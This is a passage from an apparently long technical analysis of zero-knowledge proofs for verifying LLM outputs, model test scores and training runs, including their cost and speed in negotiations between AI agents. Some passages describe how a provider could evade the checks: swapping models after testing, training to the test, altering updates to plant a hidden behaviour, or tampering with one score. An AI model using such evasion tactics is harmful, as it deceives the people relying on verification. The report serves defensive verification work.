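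Hashes can't be combined this way, so the prover must send opened columns of numbers, as in the example with four weights. If a billion numbers are arranged in about 3,200 rows of 316,000, the prover sends 100 opened columns and one combination of the rows, about 630,000 numbers in total. At four bytes each, they take up 2.5 MB, more than 800 times the size of the elliptic-curve proof.

In return, the prover does much less computation. Adding two points on zkLLM's curve takes about a dozen multiplications of 381-bit numbers, or several thousand 32-bit multiplications. FlashProve uses the hash function BLAKE2, according to 杨. One version of BLAKE2 needs about 1,100 simple operations, such as additions and bit shifts, to hash 64 bytes. Those 64 bytes can hold sixteen 32-bit numbers, so hashing takes about 70 operations per number.

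Hash-based provers can also work with smaller primes. zkLLM has to use its curve's 255-bit field, in which one multiplication takes more than a hundred 32-bit multiplications, compared with only a few for a 32-bit prime.

A provider could shorten a hash-based proof with recursion, the method in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*. But the provider would then have to prove the computation done by FlashProve's verifier, which runs for 21 seconds on one thread, or about 60 billion processor cycles at 3 GHz. That would take a long time. It could be worthwhile if thousands of people had to check the same proof, but hardly for one customer.

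### How low could the overhead go?

Sumcheck takes fewer steps than the matrix product it proves, so if every step took the same time, proving this part of the model could take less time than running it. The lowest overhead achievable in practice depends on how much faster GPUs perform the model's arithmetic than the proof's, and on the work of committing to the intermediate values.

For each token in a 2,048-token text, Llama-2-13B performs about 13 billion multiplications. It also produces about 6.6 million intermediate values, or about one for every 2,000 multiplications. Half of these values are attention scores.

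An H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit multiplications per second with its tensor cores, which are circuits built for matrix products. Field multiplications usually run on its ordinary integer circuits. If each takes about four integer operations, the GPU can do roughly 4 trillion per second, or one in the time it takes to do about 250 of the model's multiplications. A proof that takes no longer than running the model could therefore use only about eight field multiplications per intermediate value.

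| Field multiplications per value | Overhead if the ordinary run uses the GPU's full speed | Overhead if it uses a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 25 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 125 | 25 |
| 4,000 | 500 | 100 |

FlashProve is close to the bottom row. Its overhead is about 535 relative to the GPU's full speed and 94 relative to vLLM, which used slightly less than a fifth of that speed.

Getting below a few hundred field multiplications per value would be hard with current methods. Hashing one number takes as long as about 18 multiplications, and the prover has to compute and then hash an extended version of the data that is at least twice as long. For each lookup, it also commits to an inverse and often to several digits. A range of 200 to 1,000 multiplications per value seems plausible, which would put the lowest practical overhead at a factor of about 5 to 25 over ordinary serving software.

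Memory speed sets a similar limit, because the prover has to store the intermediate values and read them back. At four bytes each, the 6.6 million values take up 26 MB per token. If the lookups and the extension increase this tenfold, and the prover reads or writes all of it four times, it moves about 1 GB per token, which takes an H100 about 0.3 milliseconds. This is roughly five times as long as the ordinary run takes when the GPU works at a fifth of its full speed.

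Both estimates could be several times too high or too low. Provers could be faster if they committed to fewer values, as zkGPT did by merging rounding steps. They could also split field elements into bytes so that tensor cores can do some of the proof's arithmetic.

Newer GPUs may increase the overhead even as they make proofs faster. An NVIDIA Blackwell GPU can perform more than four times as many 4-bit operations per second as an H100 can perform 8-bit operations, but ordinary integer arithmetic has sped up much less. insideHPC's *NVIDIA Reports Blackwell Surpasses 1000 TPS/User Barrier with Llama 4 Maverick* (2025) gives a maximum of 72,000 tokens per second for a server with eight Blackwell GPUs. That is 9,000 per GPU, or about 80 times FlashProve's rate on an H100.

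If the lower limit is between 5 and 25, FlashProve's overhead of 72 to 94 could still fall by a factor of 3 to 19. At the GPU-corrected rate of 3.8-fold a year, that would take about one to two years. The engineering may go faster than before, since 杨 reports that Claude did most of the work on FlashProve's code, tests and papers. Once provers reach the limit, further savings would have to come from better hardware or a new method.

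### Longer texts

FlashProve handles 1,024 tokens, and Attestable's longest reported test covered about 16,000. The model in that test, Gemma 4 31B, accepts up to 262,144 tokens, according to the hosting service Chutes. Frontier models also accept hundreds of thousands.

Attention makes proving work grow faster than text length. Sun and colleagues timed the attention step separately on texts of up to 4,096 tokens and found that its proving time depended much more on text length than on model size. For each token, each layer of a model built like Llama-2-13B produces about 82,000 values, plus 40 attention scores for every token in the text. The table uses these numbers to estimate how the proving work per token grows with text length.

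| Length of text | Every layer covers the whole text | One layer in six covers the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 1 | 1 |
| 16,384 tokens | 6 | 1.8 |
| 262,144 tokens | 86 | 15 |

The right-hand column assumes that in the other layers, each token attends only to the nearest 1,024 tokens. Gemma 4 also mixes local and global attention. This may explain why, after adjusting for active parameters, Attestable's cost per token on a 16,000-token text was only 15% higher than FlashProve's on 1,024 tokens.

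If costs kept falling fivefold a year, offsetting a 15-fold increase would take 1.7 years and offsetting an 86-fold increase would take 2.8 years. Today's methods probably can't deliver the full 86-fold reduction, because provers could reach their lowest practical overhead first.

### Hidden reasoning and undisclosed sizes

Frontier models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they reply. The proof has to cover these tokens too, since the reply depends on them. The provider can still keep them secret by committing to them, as it does with the weights, and proving that the model generated them.

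Chutes advises developers to leave Gemma 4's earlier reasoning out of the conversation history, so a single ordinary pass can't reproduce a conversation with several turns. The model writes each reply with its reasoning in its context, but on the next turn it processes that reply without the reasoning.

Suppose a conversation has ten turns, each with a 200-token message, 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token reply. It contains 25,000 tokens, but proving each turn separately would cover 47,500 positions because each proof repeats the earlier messages and replies. The prover could reduce this to about 28,000 positions by processing the shared history once and letting each turn's reasoning and reply branch off from it, but the proof would need special attention rules for the branches.

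Another obstacle is that FlashProve doesn't keep a model's architecture secret. A company that used it for a frontier model would have to reveal details such as the number and width of the layers, from which anyone could calculate the model's size. Padding the model with unused layers could hide its exact size, but the proof would then take more computation.

### The cost of one long agent session

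Anthropic reports that a research version of Claude used 31 million output tokens in two sessions to find a new lower bound in number theory. A rough estimate for proving one session of this kind depends on five assumptions:

- The model writes 15 million tokens and reads another 15 million from files and tools.
- It has 100 billion active parameters. This is a guess, since the real number is not public.
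- The session consists of successive texts of 262,144 tokens each.
- The prover is as efficient as FlashProve with a batch of 24, and its work grows in proportion to the active parameters.
- An H100 costs $3 per hour.

Without the extra attention work, the session would take 30 million × 100 × 0.00053 = 1.6 million GPU-seconds, or about 440 hours.

| Attention | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No increase with length | 440 | $1,300 |
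| One layer in six covers the whole text | 6,700 | $20,000 |
| Every layer covers the whole text | 38,000 | $110,000 |

The assumption about active parameters probably makes these figures too high, because zkLLM's proving time grew much more slowly than model size. But no published prover can yet handle texts this long, so the estimate also assumes that developers solve the resulting memory problems.

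Proving the output of large teams of agents would take far more computation. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, several dozen Anthropic agents generated 6 billion tokens in 11 days while writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Assuming the same model size and no extra attention work, proving those tokens would take about 88,000 H100-hours, or more than 330 H100s running for all 11 days.

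Proving a random sample of texts, chosen after the provider has committed to the whole transcript, would cost less. The 30-million-token session consists of about 115 texts, so proving 12 of them would cut the cost by about 90%. This would always catch a provider that had used a cheaper model throughout, but would miss one that had altered a single text about 90% of the time. Sampling individual tokens saves much less, because each token depends on all the earlier ones. Proving only the last token of a 262,144-token text would still require proving the computation for nearly the whole text.

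## Whether a proof can arrive in time for a negotiation between AI agents

Two AI agents can exchange ten short offers in less than a second, while producing and checking a FlashProve proof for one reply takes more than a minute. Agents negotiating at this speed can't wait for a proof after every offer. Companies and governments that spend days or months on a deal have time for thousands of proofs, but they may also want proof of claims that take much longer to prove than the origin of a single reply.

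### How long the agents take

Two speed records from May 2025 used Llama 4 Maverick, the model used to test FlashProve. NVIDIA reached 1,000 tokens per second for a single user. A week later, the AI chipmaker Cerebras (2025) reported that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had measured more than 2,500 on Cerebras hardware.

Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent exchange ten messages of 80 tokens each. The table gives the total writing time at these two speeds and at a slower 100 tokens per second. The last column assumes that the agents also write 2,000 tokens of private reasoning before each message.

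| Speed | Messages only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens per second | 8 seconds | 3.5 minutes |
| 1,000 tokens per second | 0.8 seconds | 21 seconds |
| 2,500 tokens per second | 0.3 seconds | 8 seconds |

These figures exclude network delays, the time to process each incoming message, and any wait for human approval. If the owners want to read the deal before they sign it, an extra minute hardly matters. In a one-day negotiation, one H100 running FlashProve in batches could produce about 9,300 proofs.

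### The wait for one reply

FlashProve takes 59 seconds to prove 1,024 tokens at the single-request speed that Razzaq reports. The other side then has to download and check the proof.

| Step | One request | Batch of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Making the proof | 59 seconds | 221 to 226 seconds |
| Sending 18.78 MB at 100 megabits per second | 1.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Checking it on 24 threads | 17 seconds | 17 seconds |
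| Total | about 77 seconds | about 4 minutes |

Waiting for a batch to fill would add to the four minutes. A single proof costs about 5 cents of GPU time at $3 per hour, compared with less than 1 cent in a batch. For most deals, saving nearly three minutes is worth the extra 4 cents.

Shorter messages would probably not be much faster to prove, because most of the 59 seconds is fixed work.

If each agent waited for a proof of the other's last message before answering, the ten-message negotiation would take about 13 minutes. The agents could instead negotiate at full speed and prove everything at the end. A prover that accepts a transcript with several speakers, as zkAgent does with tool results, could cover all of one agent's messages in a single proof. Both agents could make their proofs at the same time, so the wait would be about 77 seconds. However, neither agent could use the other's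 proof to decide what to offer next.

The ten messages take up 800 tokens, which leaves 224 of FlashProve's 1,024-token limit for each agent's instructions. An agent that reasons for 2,000 tokens before each message would exceed the limit before making its first offer.

### What more GPUs can and can't shorten

Extra GPUs help when many requests arrive at once. With 24 GPUs, 24 requests could each get a proof in 59 seconds instead of waiting for a shared batch.

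Making one proof faster is harder, because the work has to be split across GPUs. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, enough to hold all 232 GB of Maverick's weights instead of loading them piece by piece. But the prover derives each random challenge from its earlier messages, so it has to do some steps in order. If 90% of the work could run in parallel, eight GPUs would cut the 59 seconds to about 12, and 64 GPUs would cut it to about 7. FlashProve's published timings are for one GPU, so the actual share that can run in parallel is unknown.

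More GPUs would not speed up the check, and extra processor threads barely help. Even if proving were instant, the other side would wait about 18 seconds to download and check the proof. Verifiers for other proof systems take less than a second, so a different design could remove most of this delay.

Better methods will also help, but slowly. If the time for a single proof kept falling by a factor of 1.8 to 2.4 a year, as it has since zkLLM, it would take five to seven years to drop from 59 seconds to one second.

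### Proving a score on a test

A bargainer may care less about one reply than about how the other side's agent usually behaves. For example, a buyer might want to know how often the agent keeps to agreed terms. The agent's owner could answer by proving its score on a test.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built such proofs with EZKL. They prove the model's answer to each test question, and every proof contains the same fingerprint of the weights. The owner can later prove a live reply under that fingerprint, which shows that the tested model is also the one in use. This prevents a company from reporting safety results for one version of a model and serving customers another, a fraud that South and colleagues compare to the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

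The largest language model in the EZKL tests had only 250,000 parameters. Each proof covered one token and took 2,781 seconds, and the prover needed a 219 GB key. The table shows how long a 1,000-question test would take at this speed and with two later provers. It assumes that one proof covers each question and its answer, and that the answers are one token long for EZKL.

| Prover and model | Time per question | 1,000 questions |
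|---|---|---|
| EZKL, nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds | 32 days |
| zkLLM, Llama-2-13B | 803 seconds | 9 days |
| FlashProve, Maverick, in batches | 9.3 seconds | 2.6 hours |

With FlashProve, the test would cost about $8 in GPU time. The proofs would total nearly 19 GB and take 4.7 hours to check one at a time. Since the questions are independent, 42 GPUs could make all the proofs in about four minutes, and the verifier could split the checking among several machines.

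A much smaller test might be enough during the talks. One batch of 24 questions takes about four minutes, but if the agent gets 80% right, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for 1,000 questions.

The simplest way to publish the result is to bundle the proofs for all the questions. South and colleagues warn that this also reveals every answer, which could help a competitor train a copy of the model. The risk is greater in a negotiation. If the test asks a seller's agent whether it would accept $50, $55, $60 and so on, the answers reveal its lowest price. South and colleagues suggest adding a proof that checks all the others and reveals only the total score. This takes more computation, and someone has to check that the code calculates the score correctly.

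A good score is also weak evidence if the owner knew the questions in advance, even when all the proofs are valid. South and colleagues point out that an owner could train a model to pass a particular test and then serve that same model.

The agent's instructions also matter, because a model that scores well with neutral instructions may behave differently when its owner tells it to deceive the buyer. To rule this out, the owner would have to commit to the instructions along with the weights, and prove that the agent used the same instructions in the test and in the negotiation.

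### Proving facts about training

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to stop the model's owner from preparing for the questions. Although the name is short for "zero-knowledge proof of training", the system proves how well the finished model performs, not how the owner trained it.

1. The two sides agree on a measure, such as how well the model predicts medical text, and on a range of acceptable results.
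2. The owner commits to the weights.
3. The auditor picks the texts.
4. The owner runs the model on them and proves the result.

The usual measure is the loss, which is the average of −ln(*p*) over the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct next token. In one published result that Liang and colleagues cite, extra training on medical text lowered the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, so the typical probability of the correct token rose from 27% to 37%. An owner who claims to have trained a model for medical use could prove, for example, that the model's loss is below 1.1 on passages the buyer has just chosen.

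For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 512 tokens, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds on an A100. The proofs are 17 to 20 MiB, and verification takes less than half a second. The owner also has to make a commitment once per model, which takes 138 to 206 seconds. At 13 billion parameters, proving takes 131 seconds.

These proving times are sums of separate benchmarks on synthetic data, so a complete proof could take longer. The benchmarks also ran on a GPU that no one else was using. When other users shared the GPU, Liang and colleagues saw slowdowns of up to 70-fold, enough to turn 59 seconds into more than an hour, so a negotiator with a deadline would need to reserve the hardware.

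The same method can hint at what was in the training data. If a company suspects that a model learned from its confidential report, it can ask for the model's loss on the report. An unusually low loss suggests that the model memorized the report, but a normal loss doesn't show that the report was absent, because models don't memorize everything they train on.

Proving the training itself takes far more computation, because the proof has to cover every update to the weights. Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, a system that takes 882 seconds to prove each update for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that rate, a run of 10,000 updates would take more than three months to prove.

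*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) proposes proving only a sample of the training updates. Before training, the company publishes fingerprints of the data, the starting weights and the training procedure. During training, it publishes fingerprints of intermediate results, while an auditor's device records the traffic between the machines. Without that independent record, the company could invent a consistent set of results for a run that never happened. The auditor later picks random updates, and the company reruns them and proves that they match the published fingerprints.

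The company could also commit to a limit on its total computing power before it starts. Each proof would then include a running total and show that it is still below the limit. Two states could use this to check an agreement on the size of training runs.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run, and that a working prototype would take about 36 months. Both figures are uncertain, since nobody has built the system. The design covers neither mixture-of-experts models such as Maverick nor reinforcement learning, which developers use to train models to reason. They also state that nobody has shown a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the step that calculates how to change each weight, for a model with a million parameters. They presumably mean a proof of the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use, since Kaizen proved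 backpropagation for a larger model.

As with sampled texts, these random checks can miss rare changes. The proposal checks 4,605 randomly chosen numbers in a set of results. The probability of missing every error is about 10<sup>−20</sup> if 1% of the numbers are wrong, but 63% if only 0.01% are. Similarly, if a company altered 1,000 out of a million updates to plant a hidden behavior, an auditor who checked 100 updates at random would have less than a 10% chance of finding an altered one.

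### What can be ready before the talks

An agent can prepare a proof before a negotiation if it knows exactly what the proof has to show. Proofs that answer the other side's questions have to wait until those questions are asked, and some facts can only be proved with records made long before either side planned to negotiate.

| Statement | Work before the talks | Wait after the other side asks |
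|---|---|---|
| This reply came from the committed model | 39 minutes for the commitment | 77 seconds |
| The model scored 80% on a public test | Commitment and 2.6 hours of proving | Checking time only |
| The model scored 80% on 24 questions that the buyer chose | Commitment | About 4 minutes |
| A 1.5-billion-parameter model predicts the buyer's texts well | About 3 minutes for the commitment | About 1 minute |
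| The training run stayed below a limit | Records from the whole run | Unknown |

The last row is the least flexible because a company that never recorded its training run can't decide during the talks to prove something about it. Storage is also a problem. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that saving the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model after each of 100 updates takes 81 TB. To prove older updates, the company would have to rerun them from saved checkpoints and reproduce every number exactly.

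A seller could also prove its replies to expected offers in advance. Suppose the buyer can only name a whole-dollar price from $1 to $100, and the seller's agent always picks its highest-scoring token. One H100 could prove the replies to all 100 possible first offers in about 16 minutes. The seller would then send only the proof it needed.

Preparing replies in advance stops working after a few rounds. There are 10,000 possible sequences of two offers, and proving a reply to each would take about 26 hours. For three offers, it would take more than three months. If the agent picks its tokens using a random number from each side, the seller can't prepare any replies in advance because it doesn't yet know the buyer's number.

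### Agreeing first and proving later

South and colleagues deal with slow proofs using an approach they call "predict, then prove", in which the provider sends the model's output immediately and the proof later. Two negotiating agents could do the same.

1. Both owners commit to their models and place a deposit with a third party.
2. The agents negotiate at normal speed and sign every message, so that neither side can change the transcript afterwards.
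3. Each side makes a proof of its own messages.
4. If both proofs pass, the deal goes ahead. If one fails or doesn't arrive in time, the third party cancels the deal and gives that side's deposit to the other.

For a small purchase, the agents could agree in one second and the money could move 77 seconds later. The agents could start on other deals in the meantime.

If there are too many deals to prove every one, the parties can prove a random sample, but the deposit then has to be larger. Suppose cheating gains a party *g* if nobody notices, the other side demands a proof with probability *p*, and a cheater who is caught loses both the gain and a deposit *D*. Cheating doesn't pay on average if *D* is greater than *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

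| Chance of a check | Deposit needed to deter a $10 gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than $10 |
| 10% | more than $90 |
| 1% | more than $990 |

At 5 cents per proof, skipping the check makes little sense when $10 is at stake. Sampling is more useful for very small trades. If cheating gains only 1 cent, a proof for every trade would cost more than the fraud, while checking 1% of trades would need a deposit of just over 99 cents to deter cheating.

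South and colleagues propose that the user pay the cost *c* of a proof and receive a reward of *c*/*p* if the provider fails the audit. They describe *p* as the probability of an audit, but the user breaks even on average only if *p* is the probability that an audit uncovers fraud. If one audit in 20 uncovers fraud, for example, a 5-cent proof needs a $1 reward. If the provider is always honest, the user never recovers the cost of the proofs.

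Proving later doesn't work when neither side can undo the deal. Although a third party can return a payment, a buyer can't unlearn a trade secret, and an army that has withdrawn from a position may be unable to retake it. The proof then has to arrive before the irreversible step, even if the agents have already agreed on everything else.

The deposit can also be too small. A company that stands to gain $10 million from one false message won't worry about losing $990, and a fraudster with nothing to lose can abandon one identity and start again under another. Two states have a deeper problem, because there may be no third party that both trust and that is strong enough to keep the deposit.

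Delays also give each side a chance to back out. Suppose a seller agrees to a price of $80, and the market price rises to $95 before the proof is due. The seller could withhold the proof, lose its deposit and sell to someone else for $15 more. The deposit therefore has to cover likely price changes as well as the gain from cheating. Faster proofs reduce this problem because the price has less time to move.

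An honest party can also lose its deposit if its agent runs in floating point and the integer version used in the proof picks a different token. Both sides should therefore negotiate with the exact version they can prove.

South and colleagues also note that a proof made later shows only that the owner has a model that produces this reply, not that the owner used it at the time. This weakness hardly matters if the model, the transcript and any random numbers allow only one reply. If the check accepts several replies, the owner could have chosen among them with a different model.

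### Faster checks and what they assume

Several methods are fast enough for a live negotiation, but each requires the parties to trust something that a zero-knowledge proof doesn't.

The sampling method that Anchuri and colleagues compared with zkLLM checks a random path through the model's run. The prover first commits to all the intermediate values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B. The verifier then picks a random value in the last layer, then one of that value's inputs at random from the layer before, and so on back to the prompt. For each value picked, the prover reveals the inputs and weights that produced it, and the verifier repeats the calculation. For example, if the inputs are 2 and 3 and the weights are 4 and −1, the result has to be 5.

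Checking the proof takes 12 milliseconds. The proof is about 3.4 MB, so downloading it over a 100-megabit connection takes roughly 0.3 seconds, which is longer than all the computation.

The method follows a path through the layers because similar models have similar values in their early layers. A check of isolated values might test only those layers and miss a swapped model. Anchuri and colleagues compared two versions of Llama-2-7B, one of them trained further for chat. Their values differed on average by about 0.01 in the first block of layers and 0.27 in the last. The researchers also tried to forge intermediate values that would pass the check, but none of about 3.5 million paths came close to passing.

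These tests are good evidence that the method catches a provider that runs a different model, but weaker evidence that it catches one that runs the right model and changes one number. Anchuri and colleagues show that a single path has at most a 1/*N* chance of catching such a change, where *N* is the number of values in the widest layer. Llama-2-7B gives scores to 32,000 possible tokens. A seller who wants the agent to say "refuse" instead of "accept" only has to raise one of those scores, and a random path has a 1 in 32,000 chance of starting from that score. To deter a $10 gain at those odds, the deposit would have to be about $320,000.

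This makes random paths much better suited to a customer worried that the provider has substituted a cheaper model than to a negotiator worried about a change to one decisive word. Each check also reveals some of the model's weights. Anchuri and colleagues suggest hiding these with a zero-knowledge proof of the path alone, which should take far less time than a proof of the whole run, but they haven't built it.

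TOPLOC, which the company Prime Intellect published in 2025, records a fingerprint of the largest values in a model's last layer as the model writes. Each fingerprint covers 32 tokens and takes up 258 bytes, so a 1,024-token reply adds about 8 kB. A checker runs the same model over the finished text and compares the values, allowing for small rounding differences. The check takes a single forward pass, so it is much faster than writing the reply.

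The checker needs the weights, so TOPLOC doesn't work between two parties who want to keep their models secret from each other. They would have to give the weights to someone they both trust. That person could confirm which model produced the reply, without any cryptography.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) builds on private inference, in which a provider runs a model on text it can't read. A user can hide test questions among the real ones, and the provider can't tell which are which, so it can't use the right model only for the tests. If the right model gives distinctive answers (a fingerprint) to the test questions, a substitute will probably get some of them wrong. If a substitute had a 50% chance of matching each answer, it would match all the answers in a 20-question test about once in a million tries.

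The user has to know the right answers beforehand, and could get them from slow zero-knowledge proofs that the provider made before the negotiation. The guarantee then depends on how well the private method hides the text and on how distinctive the answers are.

However, private inference is poorly suited to bargaining. The owner of a seller's agent could not read the buyer's offers or the agent's replies, and few owners would accept a deal without seeing them.

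With hardware attestation, a security chip certifies the software on a machine. The agent can then reply at close to its normal speed, because nobody has to prove each message. But noze points out that attestation shows where a computation took place, not that it was correct.

Besides the chip's maker, the parties have to trust the machine's software and physical security. Nvidia's protections for the H100 don't cover sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze. This is a modest risk for an ordinary cloud customer, because the cloud company has little reason to attack its own hardware. But in a negotiation, the machine's owner may have the most to gain from tampering with it. The two sides could reduce the risk by renting machines from a company neither controls.

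| Check | Extra delay per reply | What the parties must assume |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 77 seconds | The cryptography and the verifier's code are sound |
| Random paths | About 0.3 seconds, mostly download | The cheater swaps the whole model instead of changing a few values |
| TOPLOC | One forward pass | A trusted checker holds the weights |
| Hidden test questions | Depends on the private method | The provider can't recognize the tests |
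| Hardware attestation | Very little after setup | The chip is secure and nobody has tampered with the machine |

The parties can combine a fast check, hardware attestation, with a slower one, zero-knowledge proofs. Two agents could negotiate on attested hardware and reach a deal in a second, then hold the payment for the 77 seconds it takes to get the proofs. A seller who had broken into the hardware would still need a valid proof to get paid.
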